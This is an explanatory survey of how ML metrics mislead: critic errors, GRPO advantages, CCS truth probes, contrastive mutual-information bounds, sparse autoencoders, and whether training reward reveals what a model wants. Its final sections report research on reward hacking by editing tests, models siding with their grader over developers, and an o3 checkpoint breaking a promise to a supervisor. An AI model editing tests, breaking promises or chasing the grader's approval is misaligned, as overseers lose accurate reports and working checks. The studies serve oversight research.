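On the noisy data, direct minimisation had an almost 7,000 times smaller Bellman error than fitted evaluation did, but a six times larger value error. In both settings, choosing the critic with the lower Bellman error would have meant choosing the wrong one.

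Among critics trained by the same method and tested on data from the policy itself, the Bellman error correlated strongly with the value error. It can therefore help an engineer follow one critic's progress, but not compare critics trained by different methods or judge how accurate any critic is.

### Taking the highest of several estimates

Some algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate a state's value as the highest of its actions' estimated values. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 9 or 11. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 11 three-quarters of the time, so it averages 10.5. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages almost 11.

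The error then spreads, because the inflated value becomes part of the target for the previous state. If every step adds 0.5 and nothing corrects it, the total overestimate B satisfies B = 0.99 × (B + 0.5), so B = 49.5. A uniform overestimate of that size adds only about 0.5 to the Bellman error.

One common remedy, clipped double Q-learning, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. This can overcorrect. If both critics have errors like those above, the lower of their two estimates for one action averages 9.5. PPO's critic takes no maximum, but an engineer who deploys whichever of many saved policies has the highest predicted value will overestimate its value in the same way.

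### Critics of language models

When a language model earns 1 for a right answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will go on to answer correctly. Researchers can therefore test a critic by having the model complete the partial solution many times and comparing the critic's estimate with the fraction of correct answers. Developers also use these repeated completions, called rollouts, to label reasoning steps.

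Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) did this in *VinePPO* with 256 rollouts per step. For most of training, the 7-billion-parameter model's critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Yet explained variance, a standard measure of the share of the variation in returns that a critic accounts for, was between 0.7 and 0.9 for their PPO critics, which suggested that they were well trained.

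Both results are possible because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the model solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that gives 0.95 to every step of an easy problem and 0.05 to every step of a hard one has an explained variance of 0.81, yet it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones. Explained variance is more useful as a warning sign. *EVPO* (2026) found that a negative figure, which means the critic does worse than a constant, reliably indicated harm to training.

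By the end of training, 65% of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the true value, while 70% to 90% of averages over nine rollouts were that close throughout training. Nine rollouts can't give an average within 0.05 of one half, so most of the states must have had values well away from one half for the averages to be this accurate. That made the test fairly easy. Replacing the critic with rollouts improved the trained models, so accuracy mattered to training in this case.

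Later measurements mostly agree. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, compared a critic with a cruder forecast, the average reward of all the model's attempts at the same problem. On data the critic hadn't seen, its average error was 0.161, against 0.164 for the plain average. Each "true" value was estimated from only 20 rollouts. Such estimates are off by about 0.09 on average when the real chance of success is one half, so even a perfect critic would have shown some error, but this doesn't explain why the critic was hardly more accurate than the plain average.

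*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic's predictions at least rise and fall with the model's chance of success. In one attempt at a problem, the model considered a case correctly, then wrongly claimed that there were no other solutions. Its chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Across many attempts, the critic's prediction moved in the right direction 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end.

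Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, call this value flattening: critics distinguish good responses from bad ones but miss changes within a response. They trace it partly to the loss. Every point in a response has the same target R, the final reward, so the average squared error splits into

(mean prediction − R)² + variance of the predictions

For a successful response, predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have a loss of 0.31, of which 0.25 comes from their average and 0.06 from their spread, while a flat 0.5 has a loss of only 0.25. Over unlimited responses the true values would still give the lowest loss, so this penalty on spread can matter only when training uses a limited number of responses. In practice it may well matter, since training on three well-separated points per response cut the squared error by 11% to 36%. That change also reduced the number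 of near-identical updates from neighbouring tokens, which Li and colleagues consider a second cause.

Making the critic larger may not help. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found similar errors in standard critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They also trained a critic that reasons in writing before it gives a number, and tested how often each kind of critic picked the best of several next steps.

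| Candidates | Guessing | Standard critic | Critic that reasons first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Shan and colleagues describe the standard critic's accuracy as falling quickly towards chance, but with eight candidates it was still right 1.6 times as often as random guessing would be. The reasoning critic led to better final models, averaging 51.9% on six maths benchmarks against 50.4%, but training with it took about twice as much compute. GPT-5 was a poor critic without special training, even when given some facts about the model it was judging. A critic's value is a prediction of how well one particular policy will do, and being able to judge the mathematics isn't enough to make that prediction.

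The TPPO results also show that a critic can be useful without being very accurate. Wang and colleagues' improved critic builds each prediction by adding up contributions from successive tokens. In a controlled test, it got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss. Yet an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the new method averaged 45.9% on maths benchmarks, up from 37.5% with ordinary PPO. A critic that is right 53% of the time is still too unreliable for finding the faulty step in a proof, however well the model trained with it performs.

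### Advantages relative to a group

Many developers now avoid critics. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) credits to the DeepSeekMath project, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards:

Âᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the correct early steps of an answer that goes wrong later.

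An advantage of zero means that an answer's reward is average among the sampled answers, not that the answer is neutral or acceptable. If three answers have rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Rewards of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give the same three advantages. Training therefore makes the answer with a reward of 0.3 more likely and the one with a reward of 0.7 less likely. If every sampled answer to a dangerous request gives harmful instructions, but their rewards differ slightly, at least one still gets a positive advantage.

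When all the rewards in a group are equal, their standard deviation is zero, so programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero because each reward equals the group's mean, and a group of eight correct answers gets the same advantages as a group of eight wrong ones. *APR* (2026) notes that DAPO, a successor to GRPO, discards such groups because they contain no learning signal.

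Small groups add further errors. *CoRPO* (2025) notes that the group's average falls below the model's true average about half the time, so an answer that is worse than usual can get a positive advantage because the others happened to be weak. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, with groups of two to eight, the advantages tend to be too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, all the attempts in a group of eight fail 43% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. In the remaining groups the average success rate is 17.6%, so the program compares a correct answer with 0.176 instead of 0.1 and underrates it. According to *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation introduces another bias, and GRPO makes models overconfident about outcomes that depend partly on chance.

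A group-relative advantage can't be used to grade an answer, and its average can't show whether a model is improving. GRPO can still train good models. In Shan and colleagues' comparison, it scored 50.2%, almost the same as PPO with a standard critic.

### Checks against fresh rollouts

New runs of the policy can settle most of these questions, provided that the comparison matches the claim.

| Question | Comparison |
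| --- | --- |
| Is the policy good? | Its average return on new tasks, against a required standard |
| Did the last update help? | Returns before and after it, on the same new tasks |
| Are the critic's forecasts accurate? | Each prediction against the average of many rollouts from that state |
| Can the critic tell good steps from bad? | Its ranking of several next steps from one state against the ranking by rollouts |
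| Does the critic help training? | Matched runs with the critic, with a simple average and with no baseline |

To answer the questions about accuracy, researchers have to keep the policy fixed, and they should use states from problems that the critic hasn't trained on. They also need enough rollouts from each state. When the true chance of success is one half, the average result has a standard error of 0.11 with 20 rollouts, 0.044 with 128 and 0.031 with 256. Even with 256, a perfect critic would appear to be wrong by more than 0.05 at about 11% of such states. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts, so researchers usually check only a sample of states.

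The results apply to the policy that produced the rollouts. Further training may change its chances from the same state, so the critic then needs checking again. Rollouts also use whatever reward the developers chose. If a program marks an answer correct whenever the right number appears anywhere in it, a model that lists many numbers will get high returns, and a critic that predicts those returns accurately will pass every check on its forecasts.

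## Does satisfying an auxiliary loss show that the named property was learned?

An engineer can check a critic's forecast by running the policy and adding up the rewards. There is no such simple check on whether a network contains a record of which statements are true, or whether one of its units stands for a particular idea. Researchers who want such a thing often write an auxiliary loss for it, an extra or stand-in objective that the wanted property would satisfy. They train until that loss is low and name the result after the property. The reasoning behind the name has three steps:

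1. Anything with the property has a low loss.
2. This trained quantity has a low loss.
3. So this trained quantity has the property.

A low auxiliary loss doesn't show that the network learned the named property, even if having that property would guarantee a low loss. The conclusion also requires that little else would give a low loss. If nine other features of the network satisfy the loss equally well, and training is equally likely to settle on any of the ten, the chance that it found the named property is one in ten. Logic or mathematics can usually establish that the property gives a low loss, and the training log is enough to confirm that the loss is low. It is much harder to check that little else would give a low loss, because that is a claim about everything else in the network.

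### Searching for what a model knows

A language model may repeat a common misconception even though its internal activity contains the right answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to read the answer from the activity without using any labelled examples, since people can't label answers that they can't judge. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe, which is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. It works like this:

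1. Turn each yes–no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Run the model on both and record its activity at the last token.
2. Subtract the average activity of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the final word.
3. Have the probe turn each text's activity into a number between 0 and 1. Call these numbers *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. They are meant to be the probabilities that each text is true.

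The loss for one question is

L = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term, for confidence, adds 0.25 in that case. A probe that always answered 0 would make the confidence term zero, but its consistency term would be 1. Both terms are zero when one probability is 1 and the other is 0. After training, the probe answers "Yes" if the average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ is above 0.5.

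Swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ for every question doesn't change the loss, so the loss doesn't determine whether a high output means true or false. Burns and colleagues used whichever of the two interpretations gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, though they also describe a way to choose between them without labels.

The CCS probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for favouring one option, and probes trained on labelled answers reached 83.7%. In another test, starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. Most of the other models weren't misled by these prompts, so their results couldn't provide the same evidence.

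Burns and colleagues also stated the missing premise, that truth has consistency properties "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy".

### Any yes–no feature does as well

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this premise is false for the CCS loss. Their first theorem is that for any way of sorting questions into two groups, some probe produces that sorting with zero loss. For example, if a training set includes "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", some probe with zero loss puts both questions in the same group, even though their answers differ.

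| What the probe tracks | Cats: *p*⁺, *p*⁻ | Sum: *p*⁺, *p*⁻ | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The truth | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Whether the question contains a number | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Whether the question is under 100 letters long | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| A coin that came up tails twice | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |

The loss depends only on whether the two numbers for each question are opposite and extreme, not on how the answers to different questions relate, so all four patterns satisfy it. With 20 questions, more than a million patterns do, and only two match the truth or its exact reverse. Subtracting the averages stops a linear probe from answering "Yes" to every training question, but the probe can still sort the questions by an irrelevant feature.

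The second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Suppose a probe gives 0.3 for "Yes" and 0.8 for "No" on the sum. Averaging 0.3 with 1 minus 0.8 gives 0.25, which means "No". Replacing each output by 1 minus itself gives 0.7 and 0.2, and the same calculation gives 0.75, which means "Yes". The loss is 0.05 in both cases. The same change can be made on any selection of questions, so for every probe and any set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers. The theorem uses a corrected confidence term that treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0. The original term favoured low outputs for no good reason. For example, a probe that had to give the same output every time would have the lowest loss at 0.4.

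Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, because the theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent every pattern or that training would find a wrong one.

### "Banana", "Shed" and Alice

The researchers used three language models, Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and two versions of T5 with 11 billion, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random seeds. In the first experiment, the probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, and they did well with ordinary prompts. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Other seeds, which differed only in the probe's starting parameters, produced probes that had learned to identify neither the added word nor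 whether the review was positive.

The second experiment used a more realistic prompt than film reviews ending in "Shed". It introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion and were again poor at predicting the true answer. With the instruction-trained version of T5, this happened only when the prompt stated her opinion roughly five times.

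Farquhar and colleagues point out that calling the result an "Alice's opinion" probe would also require evidence. The probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one Alice used.

An added word can affect the result even though it is the same in both texts of a pair and might be expected to cancel. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain how in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Suppose that, along some direction in the network's activity, the "positive" text is 5 units above the "negative" text when the prompt ends in "Banana", but only 3 units above when it ends in "Shed". The usual method subtracts the overall average of 4, which leaves +1 for every banana prompt and −1 for every shed prompt. The loss rewards this kind of opposite, extreme pattern. If the statement's truth or falsity shifts the difference by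 only 0.5 either way, the added word determines the answer.

Their fix, cluster normalisation, sorts the pairs into groups with similar activity and then subtracts each group's average. In the example, this subtracts 5 from the banana prompts and 3 from the shed prompts, leaving only the 0.5 for the truth. The table shows accuracy on the reviews for one model, Mistral-7B. The simpler method in the table has no consistency loss and uses the direction in which the pairs differ most.

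| Distraction | Method | Usual averages | Group averages | Probe trained on labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | Simpler method | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | Simpler method | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The last column shows that the model's activity contained the answer, so CCS missed it because its loss doesn't single out the truth. Laurito and colleagues also found that the distractions had weaker effects than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Few of Mistral's probes learned Alice's opinion, though most were still near chance on the reviews. In another of the original experiments, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and almost half of Chinchilla's CCS probes predicted those wrong answers. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce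 that result on three other models.

### Might training find the truth anyway?

A defender of CCS can accept both theorems and argue that training favours low-loss probes for features that stand out in the activity, and that truth may be one of those features. Burns and colleagues found some support for this, since probes trained on little data often tracked truth. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the favoured feature could be knowledge, but know of no argument that it must be.

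In the original paper's results, the simpler method reaches 97–98% of CCS's accuracy, according to a 2023 analysis by Emmons that Farquhar and colleagues cite. Farquhar and colleagues also found that the two methods agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Most of CCS's accuracy therefore seems to come from pairing the texts and subtracting the averages, rather than from the consistency loss.

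A prompt's wording can also affect what a probe finds. When Farquhar and colleagues told Chinchilla to read each question literally and avoid common myths, the probes' accuracy rose. They argue that a probe for knowledge shouldn't depend on such instructions. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral, and the accuracy of CCS rose from 0.66 to as much as 0.76. A probe trained on labels had an accuracy of 0.81 with or without the instructions, which suggests that CCS didn't improve because the model retrieved different facts. Cluster normalisation made no difference in this test.

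Burns has suggested that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them all and pick out the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many different groups and famous people, and each set of beliefs would be consistent in the same way.

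A low CCS loss does not identify which property the probe learned. Suppose an auditor uses a CCS probe to check whether a chatbot agrees with a customer's mistake despite having the right answer internally. If the probe tracks the opinion stated in the prompt, it will agree with the chatbot, and the auditor will record the flattery as an honest error. The auditor could test the probe on questions with known answers, but people wanted CCS mainly for questions where nobody knows the answer.

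### A contrastive loss is not a measure of information

With CCS the loss fixes too little. A contrastive loss determines its result more fully, but people often take the result for a different quantity. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, trained a network on speech by having it pick the true continuation of a recording from *N* candidates. The other *N* − 1 candidates came from elsewhere in the data. The network gives each candidate *x* a positive score *f*(*x*, *c*) in the context *c*, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy:

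L = −average of ln[*f*(true candidate, *c*) / Σ *f*(*x*, *c*)]

They showed that the mutual information between the context and the continuation is at least ln *N* − L. Mutual information is the average of ln[*p*(*x*|*c*)/*p*(*x*)], so it measures how much the context says about what follows. If the context always makes the true continuation 20 times as likely as it would otherwise be, the mutual information is ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. (A nat is 1.44 bits.)

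A network that guesses at random has a loss of ln *N*, which gives an estimate of zero. The loss can't go below zero, so the estimate can't exceed ln *N*, which is 6.93 nats for 1,024 candidates. A good network will nearly always pick the true continuation out of 1,024, whether the context makes it a million or a billion times as likely. The true values are 13.8 and 20.7 nats, but the estimate is about 6.93 for both. An estimate of 20 nats would require about 485 million candidates. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) describes how the error grows with the true value once the estimate reaches its ceiling. For natural images, the true value is probably above the ceiling, according to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021).

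The estimate is too low even when the ceiling isn't in the way. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, prove that if the true value is *I* bits, the estimate is at most

*I* − log₂[1 + (2^*I* − 1)/*N*]

When the true mutual information is 2 bits, this estimate is 1.19 with 4 candidates and 1.93 with 64. The best achievable loss measures how well one can tell the true candidate from the others, which is related to mutual information but not the same. The individual scores don't give the mutual information either, because each context's scores can be multiplied by a constant that the loss doesn't determine, much like the constant for each prompt in a reward model.

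The loss is still interpreted as a measure of mutual information despite these results. *MInCo* (2025), a method for reinforcement learning from images, describes the loss as a lower bound on mutual information. Taken literally, this would mean that a network that only guesses has captured the most information. The paper's derivation then gives the correct expression for the bound, ln *N* minus the loss.

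### Better bounds and worse representations

Engineers mostly use contrastive training to get a useful representation, a list of numbers that makes later tasks easier. If contrastive training works by maximising mutual information, a representation with more information should be more useful. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested this on images of handwritten digits. They split each image into halves, trained encoders to relate the top half to the bottom half, and measured how accurately a linear classifier identified the digit from the encoded top half. Using the raw pixels instead gave an accuracy of about 85%.

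The first experiment used encoders that are always reversible. Such an encoder loses no information, so the true mutual information between the encoded halves of an image is the same whatever the encoder's parameters. The estimate of mutual information still rose during training, and so did the accuracy of a classifier using the encoder's output. A second experiment trained a reversible encoder to make classification hard. Classification was then less accurate from the encoder's output than from raw pixels, although the mutual information was still at its maximum.

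They also varied the critic, which here means the function that scores pairs, not a predictor of rewards. A more flexible critic gave a tighter lower bound on mutual information under a second estimator, but the resulting representation barely improved on raw pixels. The simplest critic had the loosest bound and the best representation. In a final comparison, two types of encoder had the same estimated information, but one was clearly more useful. Small networks and digit images may exaggerate these effects, but one counterexample is enough to show that more information doesn't guarantee a better representation. Ryu and colleagues later fixed the free constants and got much more accurate estimates of mutual information, but performance on later tasks did not improve.

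The lower bound also requires the wrong candidates to be independent draws. Tschannen and colleagues showed that the estimate can exceed the true value when the draws are dependent. Van den Oord and colleagues broke this condition in their speech experiments by taking the wrong candidates from the same speaker, yet this gave slightly better recognition of speech sounds (65.5% against 64.6%).

Better estimators can't remove the difficulty entirely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that reports a lower bound from *N* samples and is right 99% of the time whatever the data's distribution. They prove that with at least 50 samples, its bound will almost always be at most 2 ln *N* + 5, which is about 33 nats for a million samples. To see why, suppose that a thousand draws are all different. They may come from an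 enormous set, but a thousand draws from only ten million equally likely items would also all differ about 95% of the time. Ten million items can carry at most 16.1 nats, so a method that reported more than that whenever it saw no repeats would usually be wrong about the smaller set. The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee without assumptions about the data. McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator that has no guarantee but did better in their tests.

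This is mainly a case of mistaking one quantity for another. Suppose a company asks how much its voice recordings reveal about the speaker, and an engineer reports 6.9 nats from a test with 1,024 candidates. The company may conclude that a recording narrows the speaker down to about one person in a thousand, but 6.9 nats is the most this test can report, so the recordings may reveal more. An engineer who picks encoders by their estimated information may also reject the more useful one. The loss is still good for training. Van den Oord and colleagues' network made speech sounds much easier to recognise than standard hand-designed features did (64.6% accuracy against 39.7%).

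### Rebuilding activity from a few features

Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for describing what happens inside a language model. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, and one explanation is that the network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in the activity. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It turns the activity *x* into a much longer list *h*, in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds *x* from that list. A standard loss is

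L = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ|*h*ⱼ|

where *x̂* is the rebuilt activity and λ sets how strongly training favours few and small entries. If the network really combines a few features at a time, the true features should give a low loss. Researchers then read the entries of *h* as the model's features.

However, other features can give a lower loss. Suppose that a network has one direction for "red" and another, at right angles, for "square", and each has strength 1 whenever a text mentions a red square. Two entries, one for each direction, would reconstruct this activity exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. One entry for "red square", pointing halfway between them, would also reconstruct it exactly, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. An autoencoder with spare entries can therefore lower its loss by adding a "red square" feature that the network never used as a unit.

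Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the problem on artificial data whose true features they knew. They generated activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four current designs of autoencoder on it. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in the activity. But three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9% of them, so nearly complete recovery was possible. Another design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 yet still explained about two-thirds of the variance, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the activity without finding the features that produced it.

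### Features of a random network

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers often check whether people or other models can make sense of the learned ones. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the common automated test, in which a language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description of the feature. The language model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature, and the score is the share of predictions that are correct.

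Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this kind of test to untrained networks. They replaced the parameters of the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar size and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activity. On the largest model, the scores for features of the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one. The scores differed more on the smaller models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

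The random networks may score well because each token still has a fixed code, and the random layers pass much of it on. A feature that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and predict, even though the network has computed nothing about days. Heap and colleagues could tell the networks apart by counting how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random networks responded to only one or a few. The researchers say a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders find anything of interest in trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing.

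Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. In the most successful version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. The table compares partly random autoencoders with fully trained ones on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
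| Automated description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These autoencoders are less random than they sound. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, so a learned direction could still have a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting one. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of about 2,300 dimensions, where unrelated directions have a similarity near zero. Versions with completely fixed random directions did worse, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring about 0.6 on changing facts. So training adds something, but these measures don't show that it adds the model's own features.

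The description score still distinguishes some models well. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model built so that few of its neurons are active at once scored 0.866, while an ordinary model with the same prediction loss scored 0.605. These neurons are part of the model itself, so they can't be artifacts of an autoencoder. A high score here means that a short description predicts when a neuron is active, but it doesn't show what the neuron does.

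Reconstruction and sparsity also seem to be weak guides to whether a sparse autoencoder is useful. Korznikov and colleagues cite several 2025 studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than hoped on practical tasks or transferred poorly to new ones.

Two of the four ways of failing apply here. The loss and the data may not be enough to identify the features, and the description score doesn't measure whether the model uses them. A reader who takes "71% of variance explained" to mean that researchers found 71% of the features could be wrong by a factor of eight or more. This error matters most for oversight, because the missing features are mostly rare ones. If a model had a feature for hiding its mistakes that was active in one text in 100,000, leaving it out would hardly affect the reconstruction, and an auditor who didn't find it in the list would have little reason to feel reassured.

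## Does the training reward, or a utility fitted to its choices, show what a model wants?

Neither the reward that trained a model nor a utility fitted to its choices between outcomes is enough on its own to show an auditor what the model wants. Here, a model "wants" something if it picks actions because they lead to that thing, including in situations unlike its training, whether or not it feels anything. A model could have earned the same reward while pursuing any of many different goals. It can also rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

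### From earning reward to wanting it

The argument that a system trained on reward comes to want reward has three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when they earn more reward.
2. With enough training, it therefore finds the policy that earns the most.
3. The policy that earns the most reward is one that pursues reward.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner disputed the last two steps. Theorems support step 2, but only if the system explores enough to find the large rewards. Turner points out that a real system that tried every action would soon destroy itself. People who never try cocaine don't become addicted to it, however large the reward would be.

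His objection to step 3 uses a robot that tidies up rubbish. Suppose a person presses a button whenever the robot puts something in the bin, and each press gives a reward of 1. In a policy gradient, the reward is only a factor in the update:

change in parameter = step size × R × slope of ln π(*a*)

If the robot's only parameter is the logit for binning the rubbish, and it does so half the time, the slope is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, a reward of 1 raises the logit by 0.05. The training program uses the reward in this calculation, but the network needs only the camera image as input and need not represent the button or the reward. Turner suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater", because it strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up.

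Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for reward itself. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, for example, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. This answers a possible defense of step 3, that training selects for reward whatever the mechanism. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people mostly pursue other things. The training reward therefore doesn't identify the model's goal. A robot that pursues clean floors and one that pursues button presses can earn the same reward on every training task. They behave differently only when they can achieve one goal without the other, such as by pressing the button without cleaning anything.

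Turner also predicted that reward would not be a trained system's main goal. He argued that a robot that already pursued clean floors would avoid pressing its own reward button, because the presses would train it to care about the button instead. This argument depends on the robot acquiring its goal before it understands how its training works. Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods without planning and noted that he hadn't analysed systems that start as language models. Their pretraining text includes discussions of rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward from the first update. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

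### Planners and graders

Some systems maximise an estimate of reward. A planner, for example, predicts the results of several plans, scores each result, and carries out the plan with the highest score. If it gives 1 to binning a can and 100 to pressing its own reward button a hundred times, it will press the button. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximising reward, would behave this way, but he doubts that trained systems resemble it. A planner's estimate may also differ from the actual reward. If every press in its training data followed a binned can, the data don't determine whether a press alone should score 1 or 0.

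Another reply applies to systems that don't plan in this way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training can favour models that work out what their grader checks. Suppose a grader departs from the developers' intentions on 5 coding tasks out of 100. A model that does what the developers intended passes 95, while a model that predicts the grader passes all 100. Turner's point that training selects equally for reward and for the task holds only where the two coincide. Where they coincide, training can't remove the habit of predicting the grader, because the habit doesn't lower the model's score. The habit is also useful on every kind of task, unlike a skill for solving mazes. Turner had raised that possibility himself.

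### Cheating on tests and following the grader

Models often reward hack, which means they score well in ways the developers didn't intend, for example by editing the tests that check their code. Højmark and colleagues mention that the organisation METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and, on one of its test setups, detected a higher cheating rate than for any other public model. Such cheating is weak evidence that a model wants reward, because a model that had learned to make tests pass would also edit them, even if it had no concept of a grader.

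According to Højmark and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that training on overt reward hacking also increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the models coming to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from the task. A technique called inoculation prompting partly prevented the spread. It adds an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the hack, so the model is following instructions when it gets the reward. If the reward alone determined what the model came to want, the instruction would make no difference. The result supports Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever led to the action, which could be a tendency to cheat or a tendency to follow instructions.

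Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested reward-seeking more directly by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents swap the two. If the model follows its grader, the first copy should become less honest and the second more honest. If it follows its developers, the opposite should happen.

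They applied this to saved checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can then complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
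| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour.

The researchers found a similar trend in harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their choices among the other three changed little, which suggests that they weren't just following the documents more closely in general. But on two of the four main tests, the increase was small or uncertain.

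Training on reward hacking had a larger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to edit its tests. On one choice of coding style, the grader's preference shifted this model's behaviour by 86 percentage points, up from 33 for the original. Kimi K2.5 showed a smaller increase, from 2 to 15 points.

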